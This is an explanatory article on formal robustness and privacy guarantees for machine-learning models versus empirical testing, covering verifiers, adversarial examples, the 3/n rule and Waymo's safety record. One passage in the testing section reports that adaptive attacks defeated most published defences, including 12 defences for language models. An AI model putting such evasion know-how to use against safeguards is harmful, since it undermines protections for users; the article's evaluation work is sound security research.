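# Formal guarantees of robustness and privacy for machine-learning models, compared with empirical testing in safety-critical uses

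## Certificates and tests: what each one says about a model

A formal guarantee for a machine-learning model is a mathematical proof that the model, or the procedure that trained it, has a stated property. The alternative is empirical testing, in which engineers run the model on many inputs, or deliberately attack it, and record what goes wrong. The choice matters most in safety-critical uses, where a wrong answer can injure someone, such as the vision system of an automated car or software that helps a radiologist read scans. The main guarantees concern robustness (whether a small change to the input alters the answer), generalisation (how often the model will err on unseen data) and privacy (how much the trained model reveals about any one person whose record was used to train it).

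A trained model is a mathematical function. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Training fixes a second list of numbers, the parameters. The model uses these to compute a score for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training is also a function that takes a dataset, and usually some random numbers, and returns the parameters.

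In a robustness guarantee, the model stays fixed and the input varies. In a generalisation guarantee, the training sample varies, since the data are one draw from a much larger population and another draw would have produced a different model. In a privacy guarantee, a single record varies, because someone adds it to the dataset or removes it before training.

### Adversarial examples and the terms of a proof

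Much of the interest in robustness comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a model answers wrongly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, traces the subject to two groups. Battista Biggio, who also co-wrote the tutorial, showed with colleagues that an attacker could evade neural networks and older kinds of classifier by solving an optimisation problem to find the best change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". The changes can be too small to see on a screen or hear through a loudspeaker. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" beside a nearly identical copy that it labels "turtle". Small random noise seldom has this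 effect, so a test with noisy inputs can easily miss the problem.

A proof about such changes first needs a specification, which states the exact property to be proved and the inputs or data changes it covers. For robustness, the property is usually that every input within distance ε of x gets the same answer as x. The distance is most often L2, the straight-line length of the change, or L-infinity, the largest change to any single input value. The specification depends on a threat model, an assumption about what an attacker knows and can change. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) assume an attacker who knows every parameter of the model and is limited only in the size of the change.

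Many requirements are too vague to prove as stated. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, records participants' definitions of safety, which ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen". Nobody can prove the second until someone restates it as a list of specific requirements like the first.

A certificate is a proved statement that a model has a property for every case in a stated set, or with a stated probability. A verifier is a program that searches for the proof. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown". The property may then be false, or the verifier's approximations may be too crude to prove it, and the output does not show which.

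When a certificate holds only with some probability, the source of the uncertainty depends on the method. Deterministic verifiers have no such uncertainty, because they account for everything the network could do within the allowed changes. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Because it uses a finite number of random samples, it can wrongly certify a fragile input, with a small probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. A generalisation bound can also fail, but the chance of failure comes from the random draw of the data. Differential privacy, the standard definition of privacy for training, is itself a statement about probabilities, but a proof that it holds can be entirely certain.

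A robustness certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. It describes a hypothetical classifier that gives every input the same class with the same confidence, and so earns a certificate for every input despite being useless. It adds that an input an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the verifier also certifies at a stated radius. This measure depends on knowing the correct labels, so it cannot show whether the certified answer for a single input in the field is right.

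### A case with an exact answer

A linear classifier requires no search. For example, a classifier with two inputs, a and b, might compute the score 3a + 4b − 5 and answer "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. At the point (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. How far can an attacker move the point before the answer changes?

The points with score zero form a straight line, so the radius is the distance to that line. The weights (3, 4) have length √(9 + 16) = 5, so a change of L2 length r lowers the score by at most 5r, and only when it points directly against the weights. The score of 8 therefore reaches zero at r = 8/5 = 1.6, at the point (2.04, −0.28). Under L-infinity distance, the attacker may shift both inputs by t at once, which lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule, which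 is to divide the size of the score by the length of the weights for L2, and by the sum of their absolute values for L-infinity. Proof and attack give the same radius here, because no smaller change alters the answer and the same formula gives a change that succeeds just beyond the radius.

Converting one radius into the other weakens the guarantee. An L2 radius of 1.6 alone guarantees an L-infinity radius of 1.6/√2, about 1.13, which is slightly less than the true 1.14. The loss grows with the number of inputs, because the divisor is the square root of that number, as a theorem in Cullen and colleagues implies. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values, an L2 radius of 1.6 would guarantee an L-infinity radius of only about 0.03.

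### Why a deep network has no such formula

The linear rule works because the score has the same slope everywhere. A deep network passes its input through many layers with a nonlinear function between them, most often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is linear within any region of inputs that switch on the same ReLUs, so the rule applies there. But 100 ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns, and the nearest input that changes the answer may lie in a region with a quite different slope.

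A single bend in the score function can make the linear formula wrong. Suppose a model has one input x and the score 4 − x − 5·max(0, x − 1). At x = 0 the score is 4 and the slope is −1, so the formula puts the boundary at a distance of 4. But past x = 1 the ReLU becomes active and the slope changes to −6, so the score reaches zero at x = 1.5 and the true radius is 1.5.

With one input, anyone can see this by drawing the graph. With thousands of inputs and units, that is impossible, and the main difficulty is the number of regions. Guy Katz and colleagues showed that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. Every known complete method can therefore take exponential time in the size of the network in the worst case. Approximating the radius is also hard in general. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee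 that it will certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

### Closing in from both sides

A certificate and an attack can still bound the true radius from below and above. The one-bend function's slope is never steeper than 6, so no change smaller than 4/6, about 0.67, can bring its score from 4 to zero. This is a valid but conservative certificate. DeepFool, an attack designed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gives an upper bound. It treats the function as linear around the current point, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the answer flips. Starting at x = 0, it jumps to x = 4, where the score is −15, and stops. The adversarial example is real, but it is more than twice as far away as the boundary. The true radius of 1.5 therefore lies between bounds of 0.67 and 4.

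A certified radius is always at or below the true radius, and the size of the perturbation in a successful attack is always at or above it. Better verifiers raise the lower bound, and better attacks reduce the upper bound. A failed attack does not establish a bound.

An attack may change an image more than is necessary to fool a model, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that takes a single step. They measured the average change each attack needed to fool a network, relative to the size of the image. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, the figure was 0.047 with the earlier attack and 0.0019 with DeepFool. The earlier attack therefore overstated the network's robustness by a factor of at least about 25.

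Across a whole test set, the true share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and robustly is at least its certified accuracy and at most its empirical robustness, which is the share still classified correctly under the attacks that someone tried. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) checked a small network for handwritten digits by running a faster verifier first and sending only the unresolved images to a slower, tighter one. The certified share rose from 22% to 36%, against an upper limit of 48%, and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. The network did not change, so the extra 14 points came entirely from the verification. For the 12% of images between the certified share and the upper limit, nobody knows whether an adversarial example exists.

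### Error on new data, and privacy

In each of these comparisons, the proof gives a pessimistic estimate and the attack an optimistic one. The proof therefore gives a lower limit when a large value is good, as with a robustness radius, and an upper limit when a large value is bad, as with the error rate in generalisation.

A model's true error is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh example from the population. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has the whole population. A generalisation bound guarantees that, with high probability over the draw of the data, the true error is at most the error on the sample plus a penalty. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, calculated such bounds for an image classifier that misclassified 5.84% of test images. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the true error averaged 17.4% by their tightest method and 81.7% by their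 loosest. An older kind of bound, which depends on the size of the network's weights, came out at more than 10²¹ percent, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

The error on held-out data is an estimate that can fall above or below the true error rate, but a standard binomial calculation turns it into an upper limit as well. For 5.84% errors on 10,000 fresh images, that limit is about 6.4% at the same 99% confidence, far tighter than any limit derived from the training data. However, as *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) points out, the held-out examples are not available for learning. Limits from held-out data and from training data both assume that new data come from the same population as the old.

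For privacy, epsilon measures how much one record can affect training. The record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance called delta. Smaller values mean stronger privacy, so a proof gives an upper limit on epsilon. A privacy audit gives a lower limit. The tester trains repeatedly with and without an unusual record and measures how reliably the results show whether it was included. A single adversarial image can disprove a robustness claim, but an audit relies on frequencies over many runs, so its limit holds only with high probability.

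In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain why people hoped that the proved and audited privacy limits would be far apart. Useful accuracy often requires an epsilon of about 8, and e⁸ is roughly 3,000, which is a weak guarantee if the proved limit is tight. It mostly is tight for DP-SGD, the standard private training method, where audits have come within about 30% of the proved limit in a broad range of threat models. Modi and colleagues then added a filter that discards suspicious records during training. The proved limit stayed the same, but the audited one fell to nearly zero. This gap could mean either that the filter protects far better than anyone can prove or that existing audits miss what still leaks.

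A privacy proof sets an upper limit on leakage and an audit sets a lower limit, so if the audit's limit is higher, at least one of them is wrong. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found four implementations of DP-SGD where audits measured more leakage than the claimed guarantee allows. They traced the discrepancy to training procedures that divide the noisy sum of contributions from the records in a batch by the actual or expected batch size. The proof covered only the sum, and the batch size itself depends on whether a given record is in the dataset.

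## What testing can and cannot show

An attack or an audit can show that a claim about a model is false. Engineers more often want to use tests to argue that a system is safe enough because nothing has gone wrong so far. The strength of that argument depends on how rare failures have to be and whether anyone is trying to cause them.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

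(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 0.3%. One failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The same binomial calculation applies to tests on held-out data. For a rate per hour or per mile, n is the number of hours or miles.

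The rule assumes that the system stays the same throughout, that the test conditions match the conditions of use, and that someone notices every failure. Even when these assumptions hold, very reliable systems require impractically long tests. Civil aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for its most critical equipment. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

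The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems. They also illustrate the statistical problem with an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. If the observer sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only 50%.

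Testing many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but not enough to make the test practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they add that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

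### Attempts to get round the rule

Engineers normally repair the faults that tests reveal, so a program improves as testing goes on. Reliability growth models use past failures during this process to estimate the current failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the returns diminish quickly. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs to the aviation target and found that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take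 between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps worse than the one it removed.

Another approach is for separate teams to write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's program gets wrong is more likely to produce an error in another's. Ruling out rare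 shared errors would take the same impossibly long test that voting was meant to avoid.

Running tests faster than real time helps more, at least for some systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the tester could demonstrate the aviation target in about 16 months by Butler and Finelli's formula. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate and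 whether the test equipment can recognise a wrong answer. They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that one numerical limit applies to all software.

### What 270 million driverless miles show

The safety target for self-driving cars is less demanding than the one for aircraft, and the cars now have a long record. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND, starts from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. That minimum would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and answering more useful questions would take much more driving.

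| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Actual rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

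Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its record on injuries is convincing. Its cars were in about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in more than 1,000, so the reduction is 82%. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, but without this correction the reduction would still be about 74%. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The study's figures for all crashes serious enough to report to the police varied widely by city, from 76% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix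 to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. It is almost as long as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo has too few miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. This combined category had about three crashes, against 58 expected of human drivers, so severe harm as a whole is clearly rarer. But if only one of the three was fatal, the upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 4.7 divided by 271 million miles, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles. If all three were fatal, it is about 2.9. Both limits are above the national death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles,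 which is itself only a rough benchmark for city streets.

A large fall in serious injuries does make a fall in deaths likely, and direct evidence may be available soon. If Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, they would have a better than 85% chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. That record would put the upper limit on their death rate at the human average. Waymo's June 2026 update covered some 220 million miles up to the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace, the fleet would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. If the cars cut deaths by only 20%, the fleet would need the 11 billion miles in the table, which would take more than 50 years.

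All these calculations treat Waymo's cars as one unchanging system, but the company pools miles from every software release, on the grounds that splitting them would leave too few for each comparison. This is common practice in road safety research, and it measures the programme's overall record so far, but it does not show that the next release is safe. A new release has no miles of its own, and the earlier miles are evidence of its safety only if there is some other reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. For that, Waymo relies on a separate safety review of each release.

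Test results also may not carry over to new places. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas without appreciable snowfall. During 2026 Waymo was opening service in Houston and Dallas, preparing for Denver and three other cities, planning driverless tests on Dallas freeways and trying out a new model of car. Early results from a new city are weak evidence about rare harm. In Atlanta the cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the company's tables list as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two, and by the 3/n rule a record of zero crashes is not statistically significant until the expected number reaches three.

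Still, no proof about a neural network could replace this record, which covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors and brakes, as well as the remote staff who advise it and the behaviour of everyone else on the road. Collecting the record also didn't require anyone to define dangerous situations in advance.

### Adding what engineers already know

A test record is seldom the only evidence. Bayesian statistics can combine it with earlier knowledge, but the conclusion may then depend on an optimistic prior belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe in the million hours before testing starts.

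Conservative Bayesian methods limit this danger. The assessor states one modest belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable starting opinion consistent with it. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the approach to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). In a simplified case, suppose that before any driving an assessor is 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human average. The least favourable opinion consistent with this gives a 90% probability to a rate of exactly a tenth of the average and 10% to a rate just above the average. The odds that the car is safer than a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a fatal crash raises them slightly, because a car with the higher rate would have been more likely to have one by then. The odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, after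 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

With a starting confidence of 50%, the same calculation requires 300 million miles, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. Even with a starting confidence of 90%, the aviation target would require about 95,000 years of testing.

A justified 90% could come from the record of a development method or from a formal proof. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%, provided that someone had shown that all eight systems met the target and that the new project resembles them. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini treat verification as evidence that a program may be entirely free of some kind of fault, rather than as evidence for a particular failure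 rate, and they want assessors to assign an explicit probability to that possibility.

### When someone is looking for the failure

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators set a maximum failure probability for an AI system and that developers demonstrate compliance by random sampling. Their method makes random changes to an input, records how close the model comes to a wrong answer each time, and fits a statistical curve to estimate the chance of an accidental failure. It needs no access to the model's internals. They exclude deliberate attacks from its scope, and a simple calculation shows that this exclusion is necessary.

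Testing with random noise can correctly show that such noise is harmless and still miss a small change that an attacker could use. For example, if an image lies at L2 distance r from the decision boundary of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, an attacker can change its classification with a single step just longer than r, straight toward the boundary. A random step of length 2r succeeds only if its direction is within 60 degrees of the attacker's. Almost all directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles to the attacker's, so the chance of success is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, and a tester who tries random steps will almost certainly never see a failure.

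Researchers therefore test robustness with attacks, but the 3/n rule does not apply to these tests. The rule requires the trials to be a random sample of the conditions of use, and no one can draw a random sample of all possible attacks. Even if a weak attack fails a thousand times, that puts no upper limit on how often a better one would succeed.

Defences for image classifiers show how misleading such tests can be. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted, and found that seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small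 change to the input increases the model's error fastest. If a defence rounds off the pixel values, for example, a tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has nothing to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient with smooth approximations of such steps, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

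By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test their own defence with attacks designed to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they studied, although the original papers had included such attacks. Together, the three studies defeated or weakened 30 of 32 defences. The 32 were not a random sample, so the proportion can't be generalised to all defences, but nearly all had come with published tests that seemed to support them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Some defences meant to keep training data private have failed in the same way.

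### Adversarial training

The two defences that withstood the 2018 study both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst error within the allowed distance of each example:

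minimise over the parameters: the average of [ the maximum, over changes of size at most ε, of the error on the changed example ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the procedure approximates it with an attack. The attack starts from a random point near the example and takes several small steps along the gradient, returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The procedure then trains the model on the altered example. With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Accuracy on unaltered images also falls. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Madry and colleagues' network classified about 87% correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks.

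The network's robustness has lasted, however. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47% under attacks that could change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that makes results from different laboratories comparable. AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy only to about 44%, but it lowered the accuracy of some other published defences almost to zero. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised the best result on the same test to about 74% by using larger networks and much more training data.

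This is good evidence that adversarial training removes many adversarial examples rather than just hiding them from the attacks. But the inner attack can miss the worst change during training, and AutoAttack can miss it during testing, so the 74% is still only an upper limit.

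## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A verifier, unlike an attack, has to account for every allowed change to an input, and there are infinitely many. It can do so because a trained network's parameters are fixed and known, so a question about the network can be written as a finite set of equations and inequalities.

### A question about a network as a set of constraints

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs, where relu(z) stands for the larger of z and 0:

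y = 0.1 + relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The claim to prove is that the output y is always positive. A graph shows that y stays at 0.1 until x = 0, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so its minimum is 0.1 and the claim is true. A verifier has to reach the same answer by calculation.

It starts by assuming the opposite of the claim. Writing u and v for the outputs of the two ReLUs, a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these lines:

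- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- u = max(0, x)
- v = max(0, x − 0.5)
- y = 0.1 + u − v
- y ≤ 0

If no values satisfy them all, the claim is true; otherwise, the x in any solution is a counterexample. Robustness questions have the same form, with the first line giving the allowed range of every pixel and the last requiring some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one.

Every line except the two ReLU lines is linear, and computers can solve thousands of linear constraints quickly. Each ReLU also becomes linear once the verifier assumes it is on (x ≥ 0 and u = x) or off (x ≤ 0 and u = 0). Two ReLUs give four combinations. With both off, y is 0.1. With only the first on, y is 0.1 + x, and with both on it is 0.6. The fourth combination is impossible because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. No combination allows y ≤ 0, which proves the claim. This method always works in principle, but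 a network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

### Why deciding the question is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that complete verification is NP-complete, even for simple properties. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, and here a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

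The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. One such problem is 3-SAT, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". A network with one hidden layer can represent any list of these clauses. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The example clause is false only when q is true and p and r are false. The unit relu(q − p − r) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for all other true or false values. With one such unit for each clause, the sum of the outputs is the number of false clauses.

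The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, so for each variable the network computes relu(p) − 2·relu(p − 0.5), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input with no violated clauses and no fractional values exists exactly when the original list of clauses has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does.

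This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are much easier. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 entrants solved all 100.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers

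SMT solvers are general-purpose programs that combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. An ordinary SMT solver splits each ReLU into two cases and may have to check a huge number of combinations. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, delays this splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that repeatedly adjusts variables until all are within their bounds.

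Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLUs. In the example, x = 0, u = 0, v = 0.1 and y = 0 satisfy them. But v should be 0, because x − 0.5 is negative. Reluplex can repair this by raising x to 0.6, so that x − 0.5 equals v, but then u should also be 0.6. Correcting u raises y to 0.6, and bringing y back to 0 requires v = 0.7 and therefore x = 1.2, which is out of range.

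When repairs to one ReLU have failed five times, the program splits that ReLU into its two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then u and v are both 0, so y = 0.1. This contradicts y ≤ 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then u = x, and y ≤ 0 requires v to be at least x + 0.1. That is positive, so the second ReLU must be on, which makes v = x − 0.5 and y = 0.6. This is also a contradiction.

The proof needed a split on only one of the two ReLUs, because the bounds settled the other. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect in 45 larger networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, where splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the program can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

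These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified. In a test of eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered every question within 93 seconds, while none of four general SMT solvers answered more than two. Harder questions still took a long time. One property took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and timed out on four others, and another took 50 hours on a single network. Researchers are still extending the method, for instance in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for the convolutional networks commonly used on images.

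Mixed-integer programming is another exact approach. It gives each ReLU an extra variable s that must be 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. For the first ReLU in the example, the constraints are:

u ≥ 0, u ≥ x, u ≤ s, u ≤ x + 1 − s

These constraints force u to equal x when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. The solver first lets s take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem, and splits into cases only if that doesn't settle the question. Katz and colleagues also tried Gurobi, a commercial solver of this kind, on their eight questions. It solved three within about a second and ran out of time on the five that required splitting.

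The constants in these constraints come from the range of x, so the problem is easier to solve when the solver starts with narrower ranges. Much of the progress since 2017 has come from calculating narrow ranges quickly.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity in the network, one layer at a time. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the high end where the weight is negative. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

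In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so u lies between 0 and 1. The input to the second ReLU lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so v lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower bound on y is then 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4. Since this is below zero, the verifier must return "unknown", although the claim is true.

The calculation combined u = 0 with v = 0.5, which cannot occur together because the first requires x ≤ 0 and the second requires x = 1. Intervals do not capture the dependence of both ReLUs on the same input, and in a deep network the resulting error tends to grow with every layer.

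### Linear bounds and how to optimise them

Linear relaxation keeps track of the input. In 2018 Huan Zhang and colleagues published CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range in question. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. (A ReLU that is on or off over the whole range is already a straight line and needs no enclosure.)

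A lower bound on y needs the lower line for u, which increases y, and the upper line for v, which decreases it:

u ≥ αx

v ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

Substituting both gives:

y ≥ 0.1 + αx − 0.25x − 0.25 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.15

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum is at one end of the range and equals −0.15 − |α − 0.25|. In a deep network, CROWN makes the same substitution one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. The result is a single linear formula in the original inputs, and its minimum is as easy to find as the radius of a linear classifier.

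CROWN picks each slope by a rule of thumb, usually whichever of 0 and 1 keeps the lower line closer to the ReLU. For u, both are equally close. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.4, no better than the interval bound, and a slope of 1 gives −0.9, which is worse.

α-CROWN, a later version, treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the program can stop at any time and still have a valid result. In the example the best slope is 0.25, which makes the x term vanish and gives y ≥ −0.15.

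That is still below zero, and no other choice of lines can improve it. At x = 0 the true value of v is 0, but its upper line allows 0.25, and no lower straight line stays above the ReLU over the whole range. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately has the same limit. The solver from the previous section would also start at −0.15, because letting s vary between 0 and 1 allows the same values of u and v.

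One way past the limit is to add a constraint, called a cutting plane, that links several ReLUs. Since x − 0.5 is always less than x, v can never exceed u, and this fact alone gives y ≥ 0.1. Cutting planes are easy to spot in a network with two ReLUs, but finding useful ones among thousands of units requires a separate search.

### Branch and bound

The more general remedy is to divide the problem into parts and calculate new bounds for each. Splitting the example at x = 0 gives two halves.

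For x between −1 and 0, both ReLUs are off and y is exactly 0.1. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is on, so u = x. The input to the second now ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, which lowers its upper line to v ≤ 0.5x. Therefore y ≥ 0.1 + x − 0.5x = 0.1 + 0.5x, which is at least 0.1. Since y is positive on both halves of the range, the claim is proved.

Intervals could also have proved it with more splitting. On the right half they still give −0.4, but after another split at x = 0.5 they give 0.1 on each piece. This trade-off comes up constantly in verification, since a tighter bound leaves fewer pieces to check but takes longer to calculate for each one.

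A branch-and-bound verifier usually begins with an attack, because a counterexample would settle the question at once. If the attack fails, the verifier calculates a bound. If the bound is too weak, it picks a ReLU that could be either on or off and splits the problem into those two cases. It drops each case it can prove and continues with the rest. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact minimum, so the search must eventually end.

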